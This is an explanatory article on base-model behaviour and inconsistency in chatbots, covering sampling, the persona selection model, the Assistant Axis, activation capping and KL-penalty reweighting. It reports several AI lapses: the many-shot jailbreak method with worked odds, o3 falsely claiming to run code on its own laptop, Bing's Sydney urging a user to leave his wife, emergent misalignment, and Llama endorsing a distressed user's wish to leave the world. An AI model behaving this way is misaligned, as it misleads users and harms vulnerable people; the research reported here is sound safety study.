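# Base-model behaviour as a source of inconsistent outputs in instruction-tuned chatbots

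## What a base model is and how it becomes a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. Its developer first trains the model on a very large collection of documents, which produces a *base model*, and then trains it further to answer requests as a helpful assistant. Even after this training, some replies look like the base model's output, and the chatbot can handle the same request differently on different occasions.

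A developer described an early case on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Unexpected behaviour of a fine-tuned model*. The developer had fine-tuned a chatbot, which means training an existing model further, on example questions and answers. Some examples paired questions about politicians with replies such as "I'm not interested in politics". This worked until a coding error sent the model prompts whose structure did not quite match the training examples. The bot then replied to a question about a politician that "this guy is a bad person and should be banned from politics", and it gave reasons when the developer pressed it. Correcting the code restored the normal behaviour. The developer concluded that either live prompts must closely follow the format of the training examples or the examples must cover several formats.

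This anecdote is about an early model, from before ChatGPT existed. The thread's number on the forum places it after OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, from about July 2021, and before *OpenAI Announces Text and Code Embeddings in the OpenAI API*, a thread about a launch that OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) dates to January 25, 2022. OpenAI told customers in the beta announcement that every fine-tuning job started from a base model, so the developer's own examples were probably all the assistant training this bot ever had. There may not have been many of them, since OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) said customers could benefit from fine-tuning with fewer than 100 examples. The same page reported that fine-tuning had cut one customer's unreliable outputs from 17% to 5%, though this is a vendor's figure.

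The developer didn't post the two prompt formats or a comparison with the untouched base model, so the story doesn't show where the hostile opinion came from. It does suggest that behaviour trained in one format may not carry over to another.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence. It repeats this process for each token in the reply, so every drawn token becomes part of the context for all later ones.

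A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If token *i* has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that a bot with instructions to stay out of politics has three possible first words for its reply, and that "This" is the start of an insult. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the real one:

| First word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
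| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm" | 99.0% | 90% | 70.3% |
| "He" | 1.0% | 9% | 22.2% |
| "This" | 0.01% | 1% | 7.4% |

The insult would open about 100 replies in 10,000 at T = 1 and about one at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which in principle removes the randomness, though in practice the system running the model can still introduce some.

### The base model

Pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next in each training document. Formally, it minimises

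L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The objective contains nothing about being helpful or truthful. It does reward a good deal of competence along the way: Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly requires a grasp of long multiplication.

Base models and assistants respond differently even to very simple requests. Teaching slides from the University of Washington show a base model continuing the text "Q: What is 2+2? A:". The model writes "Four", adds that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and then writes a heading in Chinese about how fast one would have to travel to catch up with light, followed by a paragraph on relativity. A post-trained model asked "What is 2+2?" replies that 2 + 2 equals 4 and stops.

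The base model also gave the right answer, but it kept going because a web page that contains one question and answer usually continues with something else. Another set of slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows the same pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model generates George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

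A base model can still work as a rough assistant if the context makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues cite 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, who did this without further training by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still predicting how a document would continue, but the document was now a transcript of good answers.

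### Post-training and the chat template

Besides such prompting, developers use post-training, which covers all training after pre-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example dialogues with good replies. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* explains that the loss is the same as above, except that it is summed only over tokens the assistant should produce. In a long dialogue, these tokens can come from every assistant turn or just the last one, and the user's words serve only as context. Manning considers around a million prompts sufficient, with diminishing returns beyond that. Customising a model for one narrow task can take far fewer examples. In 2021 OpenAI told customers that the benefits began to show with fewer than 100 examples and that performance kept improving as they added more.

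The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces its methods. In the classic version, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, people judge which they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those judgements as a numerical reward. Training then makes high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was at the start of this stage. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Marks and colleagues distinguish the model from the Assistant, the character whose turns the model writes. The distinction is useful because a fault can lie in either.

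All of this training uses a fixed format. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which a chat template uses special markers to separate the system's, user's and assistant's text. When it is the assistant's turn, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then generates tokens until it produces the marker that ends the message.

The operator, the business or developer that deploys the model, uses the system role to give standing instructions, called the system prompt. An airline might tell its chatbot to discuss only bookings. The system prompt comes at the start of the sequence, and users usually cannot see it. It consists of tokens like any others, which the template marks as the operator's. Only post-training makes the model treat that mark as a reason to follow the instructions.

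Without the chat template, a model loses much of its assistant behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, the line "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed the quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for Python code, as though the request were a string inside such a file. In their experience, post-trained models outside a dialogue write much as base models do, with some exceptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not continue instructions for making anthrax in any of their trials. The forum developer's slip led to a milder version of the same change, because that prompt was also in a format that the fine-tuning had not covered.

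### Four kinds of inconsistency

People who complain that a chatbot is inconsistent may mean any of four things.

One kind of inconsistency is run-to-run variation, where the same model gives different outputs for the same input. In the forum thread *Inconsistent Output from Fine Tuned Chat GPT-3.5 Model*, a developer who had fine-tuned ChatGPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples reported that replies to a fixed set of prompts varied greatly and often missed the intent of the training data. The post lists the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data but not the temperature, and ordinary sampling could explain much of the problem.

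Rewording a request changes the input, so a model can consistently give different answers to "Can I return this?" and "I want my money back", even at temperature zero. The form of a question can also affect the answer. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its preliminary reasoning, opened its reply with "No", then reversed itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. They quote only one wording, so the example illustrates the effect of a question's form but does not measure it.

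In persona drift, a chatbot's replies gradually move away from the Assistant's usual character over a single conversation, so an operator who tests the bot only with single questions won't see it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, who found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, shifted a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant, and that the model's behaviour became less assistant-like at the same time.

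The last kind is a sudden break out of the assistant role. When a user message contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 produced many lines of Python, apparently the rest of a script that calls Anthropic's service. Marks and colleagues suggest that in training documents this string tends to appear in code that assembles a chat prompt with the same speaker labels as Anthropic's template, so the context fits a program as well as a conversation. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, who in 2023 asked an assistant to repeat one word many times and got output that eventually degenerated into something like raw training text.

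Each of these may have a different cause, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Lowering the temperature, for example, reduces variation between runs but does not stop an answer from depending on how the request is worded. Only the sudden breaks look at first glance like reversion, meaning output that resembles what the base model would have written in the same context. The politics bot is hard to classify because a change in the input triggered its behaviour, as with a reworded request, but the result was an abrupt departure from its role.

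### Two meanings of "base model"

The developer whose ChatGPT-3.5 replies varied also wrote that "the base model" had given consistent and expected answers. The developer meant the vendor's uncustomised chatbot, which had already been through post-training. A reader who took "base model" to mean a raw text predictor would wrongly conclude that base models are consistent and that later training makes them less so.

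OpenAI's own pages use "base model" in two senses. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* calls ada, babbage, curie and davinci "GPT-3 base models", and those were raw predictors. *Fine-tuning best practices* uses the term for whatever model a customer started from, chatbots included, when it states that customers' fine-tuned models stay available until "their base models" are retired. From here on, "base model" means only the raw predictor.

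### Three explanations

There are three main accounts of why these lapses happen. On the persona view, which Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, a base model can write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one. A lapse, on this view, occurs when the context calls up a different character or none. On the reweighting view, post-training only makes some of the base model's possible outputs more likely and others less likely, so an unwanted reply becomes rare but is still possible. The third view attributes lapses to gaps and side effects of post-training, the random sampling of tokens, and how the provider runs the model, rather than to the base model itself.

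## The view that the assistant is a character the base model plays

A base model continuing a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum has to predict what a particular person would write next. The persona view holds that an assistant's replies come from the same ability, with the model predicting what a helpful AI would write next in a conversation. On this view, the model keeps doing so only while the text it has received looks like that sort of conversation.

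### From simulators to the persona selection model

The idea is slightly older than ChatGPT. Writers on AI risk used to debate whether an advanced AI would be an agent that pursues goals by itself, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the September 2022 essay "Simulators" that models like GPT are simulators, which can write the words of an agent, a genie or an oracle without being any of them. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues made the related argument that role play is a useful way to understand what chatbots do.

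The writer nostalgebraist later pointed to a problem with the role itself in an essay called "the void". According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, ChatGPT's first system prompt opened with little more than a statement that "Assistant" was a large language model from OpenAI. That doesn't settle whether the character is warm, sarcastic or robotic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarise the essay as arguing that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that patterns from the training data, which describe quite different kinds of assistants, fill the gaps. If that's right, some inconsistency results from how the Assistant role is defined.

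Marks and colleagues do not present their persona selection model as a new idea, but they state the idea more precisely than earlier writers did. They claim that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines the language model's picture of one of them, the Assistant.

"Refines" has a specific meaning here. After pre-training, many versions of the Assistant are possible, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of the versions that would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. Post-training therefore leaves a probability distribution over Assistants, and the conversation itself narrows the distribution further. In symbols, this amounts to

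P(reply | context) = Σₖ P(character k | context) · P(reply | character k, context)

where the weight on each character depends on how well it accounts for the text so far:

P(character k | context) ∝ P(character k) · P(context | character k)

The equations describe a model's output and don't imply that it stores a weighted list of characters. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support the strictest version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only shifts the characters' weights.

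Many-shot jailbreaks show how the arithmetic can produce a lapse. The user fills the prompt with sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a harmful request of their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that post-training leaves a 0.1% probability on an Assistant that complies with everything, and that each sample exchange is ten times as likely to come from that character as from the usual one. The model's parameters don't change, but the samples are evidence about which character is speaking, so they raise the probability to about 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four.

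Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is a single character who stays the same in every context, that the model always stays in character, or that it plays the part well. They also accept that post-training teaches new skills, such as Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, which no character in the pre-training data could have known.

### When the text stops looking like a conversation

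In the jailbreak example, the model still writes an Assistant, though a bad one. A context can also make it likely that the text isn't a conversation at all. The clearest example is the message that contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which led Claude Opus 4.5 to continue a Python script.

Anthropic's standard dialogue format labels the two speakers "Human" and "Assistant". If the user's message is a single word in curly brackets, the model receives a blank line, the human's label, the bracketed word, another blank line and the Assistant's label. A programmer writing a Python script to call Claude would write exactly the same sequence, because curly brackets in Python can mark a slot that the program later fills with the user's text.

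If the text is a conversation, someone has typed an odd message and the Assistant should answer, perhaps by asking what they meant. If it is a script, the message is complete, and the next characters should be closing quotation marks, followed by code that sends the message to Anthropic's servers. Claude Opus 4.5's output, which Marks and colleagues print in an appendix, began with three quotation marks, which close a multi-line string in Python, and continued with code of that kind.

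A question about a late parcel almost never appears at that point in a published script, so for ordinary messages, a real conversation remains far more likely. A bare placeholder is common in scripts and rare in real conversations, so it makes a script the more likely reading. An operator could trigger the same lapse by accident if a bug in its software sent the placeholder without filling it in.

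Marks and colleagues infer all this from one printed output. They don't report how often the message produces code or compare it with other placeholders. Still, the closing quotation marks are hard to explain any other way, because they end a string that neither the user nor the model had opened.

### Borrowed characters

In other lapses, the conversation stays intact but the Assistant shows traits that no developer probably wanted. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, the reply referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie".

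Marks and colleagues attribute these claims to the characters the model draws on, many of whom are human. The sugar reply is weak evidence for this, since human-written examples in post-training could also contain phrases like "our bodies". The claims about the blazer and the laptop are harder to trace to post-training, because developers have no obvious reason to reward an assistant for claiming to own either.

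In another trial, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of runaway AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of post-training encouraged this goal. The trial suggests that the model drew on those stories and thought experiments when it had to supply a secret goal. It doesn't show that the Assistant has one, because the opening words already presupposed it.

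Microsoft's early chatbots gave the public its first view of such behaviour. In 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked for two hours with the new Bing chatbot, whose persona became known as Sydney. Its replies grew increasingly bizarre, and it urged him to leave his wife. Understanding AI describes how, a year later, users of Microsoft's Copilot sent it a message complaining about its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about a legal duty to worship it. Copilot often replied as a tyrant who demanded obedience. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched the problem within days. The Copilot case suits the persona view because the user's message supplied the character. Roose's conversation became stranger over many turns, and a transcript alone can't show what changed in the model during that time.

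### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes inside the model in *The Assistant Axis*, the study of persona drift that Marks and colleagues cite. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can read activations only if they can run the model themselves, so Lu and colleagues used three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

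Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to classify each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. They then averaged the activations separately for each role's fully played and partly played replies. A role could therefore produce two vectors, and the 275 roles yielded between 377 and 463 in total, depending on the model studied. They also averaged the activations for the default Assistant, using either neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.

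Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar main direction in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

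For their experiments Lu and colleagues used a simpler definition that gives nearly the same direction:

Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

The projection of a reply's activations onto this axis measures how Assistant-like the reply is. All the directions that separate the roles together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

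Adding a multiple of the axis to the activations changes the model's behaviour, so the axis has a causal effect. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

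The persona view predicts that something like this axis should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma over the chatbot's own replies and found almost the same main directions. They also took the axes from the chatbot versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added them to the activations of the corresponding base models, and had those models complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Because both tests started with replies or axes from the post-trained models, they show that the base models already use this direction, but not that the Assistant existed before post-training.

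### Drift during a conversation

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had a second model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. The replies stayed in the Assistant's usual range in the coding and writing conversations but moved far towards the other end in the therapy and philosophy ones. All three models tested behaved this way, whichever of three models played the user.

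Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written, so "drift" is not quite the right word if it suggests that a model slides a little further with each turn. In conversations about feelings or machine consciousness, users keep sending messages that lead the model away from the Assistant.

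An ordinary request can also return the model to the Assistant character. In one test, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for plain explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and its activations returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns.

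Both results fit the idea that context selects the character. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation gets longer, which is a rival explanation for some drift. It can't explain the drift in the conversations here, because Lu and colleagues gave the target model no system prompt. Both effects could occur in an operator's chatbot, which always has a system prompt.

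Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen tended to behave worse when it was further from the Assistant. They set up 2,750 opening turns in which it played various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Replies near the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful answers. The rate rose with distance, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5, but it also depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, and can't by itself identify which character the model is playing instead.

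### Activation capping

If drift is movement along an axis, developers could try to block the movement. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although in practice it sets a floor. At chosen layers it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it and τ is the floor. Suppose that v has length one and the floor is 5. A projection of 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, and nothing changes. Most ordinary replies should therefore need little correction. The best results came from a floor near the average value for default Assistant replies, applied to eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama.

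Lu and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona willing to do harm. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's public summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so their results may overstate the reduction. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of about 26% for even the least susceptible model.

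There is less evidence that capping prevents natural drift, and it comes from individual conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and finally wrote of leaving the world behind, and Llama's reply endorsed the wish. When the same user messages were replayed with capping, Llama's replies treated the user's words as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

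None of these experiments used a frontier model or one that reasons before it answers, and the simulated users may not write like real ones. An operator who rents a closed model can't apply capping, because it requires access to the model's activations. Lu and colleagues measured harmful replies and general ability, but not whether a chatbot follows a rule such as discussing only bookings.

### Attractor states

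Lu and colleagues' models moved in response to a user, whereas Ko and Geiping had chatbots debate each other without a user, for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics. They converted every message into a vector that represents its meaning and style, subtracted the topic's average, and tracked where the conversations ended up.

When two copies of the same model talked to each other, their conversations started in a region shared across models and ended in one specific to that model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within its own. Selected runs with different random seeds ended in comparable regions, as did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states that a dynamical system tends to settle into.

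When two different models talked to each other, they influenced each other unequally. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would have with a copy of itself) to 1 (it moved all the way to its partner's region), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too.

This is a source of inconsistency for anyone who runs one chatbot against another, and tests with human users would miss it. The result supports the persona view only in part. If the view is right, we would expect a chatbot to have a default character that its partners can change. But Ko and Geiping measured text, not activations, so their regions may reflect habits of style as much as character.

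In 2025, Anthropic reported that at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made of little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. Such feedback could greatly change a conversation without any change in the character the model was playing.

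### What lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. They describe a range of possibilities that differ in how much the model does apart from playing characters.

The view at one end of the range is that the model works like an operating system. It runs the simulation and has no aims of its own, so any goals belong to the characters. Post-training might add something simple, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the model writes, but it would not add a new source of goals. On this view, a developer who fully understood the Assistant character would rarely be surprised by the model's output, except when the model made errors or stopped playing the Assistant altogether.

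An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character the model writes. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose a developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the user gets a false impression although no character has lied. Such a chatbot could seem consistent within each reply but inconsistent across topics, and studying Alice alone wouldn't reveal why.

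At one extreme, the model itself has goals, perhaps quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Internet culture calls this the shoggoth, after a tentacled monster that wears a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues see evidence against strong forms of this idea in the way post-trained models write outside the chat format, which usually shows no more sign of goals than base-model text does. They see evidence against the opposite extreme, that the model is a pure predictor, in a coin-flip test where a model's predictions favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. They think the evidence so far does little to decide between the positions.

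They are also unsure how long their account will hold. Reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games to imitate. Using much more of it could therefore produce behaviour that no character explains. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they have the impression that the persona model was no worse at predicting behaviour by the end of the year. One commenter on their post instead expects heavy training to distort the Assistant gradually, until it is no longer much like a simulated character.

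A related dispute is whether the Assistant is a role like any other. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona model, about whether a model writing the Assistant is doing anything different from a model playing John F. Kennedy. Lindsey asked whether post-training really makes the two different and pointed to evidence that it may not. If it doesn't, the Assistant is just the most likely role in most contexts, and a strong enough cue for another role should displace it. If it does, such cues should work less often than they would on a base model.

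### Can a story about characters be wrong?

An account that allows for any character can explain almost any output after the fact by naming a character who would have written it. A commenter on the persona selection post raised this objection to one of the post's main pieces of evidence, emergent misalignment. After researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, some of the models' replies on unrelated subjects expressed a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, a person who slips security holes into code is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training made the models more likely to play malicious characters.

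The commenter replied that the account would have explained the opposite result equally well. Decent programmers write most insecure code without realising it is insecure, so a model that learned to write such code and stayed friendly would also have been in character. Only predictions made in advance could settle whether the account is right.

A co-author replied that the training examples didn't look like honest mistakes, since they inserted security holes for no apparent reason. The co-author added that the account predicts only a rise in malicious replies compared with the model before fine-tuning, and such replies remain rare even afterwards. The co-author also cited a cleaner experiment, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The commenter admitted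 that this result was harder to reinterpret.

The objection has more force against how Marks and colleagues handle cases that don't fit. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradicted themselves about simple sums, and complied with harmful requests after a string of near-gibberish. People rarely behave like this. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to a model that is trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. They compare it to a novelist whose character states that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure, and neither would count against the persona model. The error would count against it only if the number had some purpose besides portraying the character, such as sending readers a coded message. Hardly any of the lapses an operator sees could meet that condition, so in practice they can't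 count against the account.

The explanation of the curly-brackets case is easier to test, because it implies which other inputs should have the same effect, and anyone with access to the model could try them. Placeholders that often follow the human's label in published scripts should produce code, while equally strange strings that don't appear in scripts should get a puzzled reply from the Assistant.

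## The view that training only reweights the base model's outputs

Suppose a base model receives the start of a web page where someone has just asked for an opinion of a politician. It could continue with praise, an insult, a polite refusal or another question. On the reweighting view, post-training only changes how likely each continuation is, and a lapse is one of the unlikely continuations. This explanation doesn't depend on which character is speaking, and it gives exact numbers for one common form of training.

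### The best policy under a KL penalty

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback needs its penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A model that maximised reward alone would always give the highest-scoring reply, because any chance of giving a lower-scoring one would reduce its average reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

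The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they are the same. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of reply y before this stage of training and p(y) its probability afterwards. Then

KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

and training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β · KL(p, p₀)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the price of moving away from p₀. The two sums combine into one:

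J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of p\*, the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p, p\*)

Z doesn't depend on p, and KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when p equals p\*. The best policy (the model's way of choosing replies) therefore gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β).

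Korbak and colleagues interpret this reweighting as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The persona view also uses Bayes' rule, but to update beliefs about characters rather than single replies, so both views can be right about the same model.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so a reply that had some probability before this stage keeps some afterwards, however low its reward. The formula that turns scores into token probabilities never produces an exact zero either, so in principle every possible reply keeps some probability, though in practice it matters how small that probability is.

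A finite reward cannot impose an absolute ban. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution would set the probability of every reply containing a curse to zero and keep the relative probabilities of the other replies unchanged. Software outside the model can achieve this by discarding any reply that contains a curse and sampling another.

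### A worked example

Take the airline chatbot with instructions to discuss only bookings, and sort its possible replies into those that keep the rule and those that break it. If all the replies in each group earn the same reward, the formula gives

odds of a breach after training = odds before × exp(−gap / β)

where the gap is the difference in reward between keeping the rule and breaking it. With a gap of 5β, training divides the odds of a breach by about 148.

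| Probability of a breach before | Odds before | Probability of a breach after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.17% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 40% |

The first row might describe a customer who mentions an election in passing. The third might describe one who pastes in a long political argument from a web forum, which a text predictor would nearly always continue with more political argument. The reward gap and the penalty are the same in both cases, but the breach is about 34 times as common with the pasted argument. The gap would have to be about 8.6β to reduce the breach rate to 0.17% in that case too.

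The reweighting view accounts for a chatbot that seems reliable in testing and then fails on an odd input. If each ordinary conversation had a 0.17% chance of a breach, an operator who ran 100 of them would have about an 84% chance of seeing no breaches.

The example assumes that the same reward gap applies in both contexts. But training computes rewards only for the prompts in its dataset. If none of them resembles a pasted forum argument, the formula isn't guaranteed to hold in that context, and the real rate could be higher or lower than 5.7%.

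### How real training differs from the formula

The p₀ in the formula is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the raw base model. Two recent textbooks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describe this choice as common or usual. The 20% and 90% in the example would then be the fine-tuned model's breach rates, which training on example dialogues may already have lowered.

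The reference model can also change between rounds of training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the supervised model as the reference in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint in each later round. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards and the same β, the effects would multiply. Two rounds with a reward gap of 5β would reduce a 90% breach rate to about 0.04%.

Real training only approximates the optimum. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, nobody can list every possible reply and compute its new probability. Training instead samples some of the model's replies, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, many times over. A breach with a probability of one in 10,000 will rarely appear among the samples, so training will rarely penalise it directly.

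*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that two training methods with the same theoretical optimum in every round gave different results. One method replaced the reference model after each round. The other kept the original reference but steadily weakened the penalty, on a schedule chosen to match the first method's optimum. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, but replacing the reference worked better still. The formula alone can't predict that last difference, because the two methods share an optimum.

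The reward is also an approximation of what people want. Korbak and colleagues note that in three earlier projects, the people who rated replies agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. If raters often disagree about whether a reply broke a rule, the learned difference in reward between following the rule and breaking it may be small.

Some recent training uses no KL penalty. This is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer against other answers to the same question and includes a KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 refinement, removes the penalty, and *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats DAPO as the state of the art. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised the average score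 of Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics tests from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it.

These results come from research on mathematical reasoning and don't show which penalties companies use to train commercial chatbots. Still, they weaken the simplest version of the reweighting view. Without a penalty, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, regardless of the base model. If models trained without a penalty stay close to their base models anyway, the cause must lie in the training process.

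### Comparing the two models token by token

Researchers can check how close an instruction-tuned model stays to its base model by giving both the same text and comparing their predictions. Interest in this comparison grew after Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could produce a good assistant. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, according to which a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

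In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence for this view. They had an assistant answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the assistant's reply so far, then checked where the assistant's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

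Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the assistant's tokens also ranked first for the base model, and 92.2% were in its top three. In one answer from Llama 2, the facts about a dog breed, including its name, weight and length, consisted mostly of tokens that the base model also ranked first. The shifted tokens, those outside the base model's top three, were more often words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone, structure the answer or begin a refusal. The differences were largest near the start of a reply and shrank as it went on.

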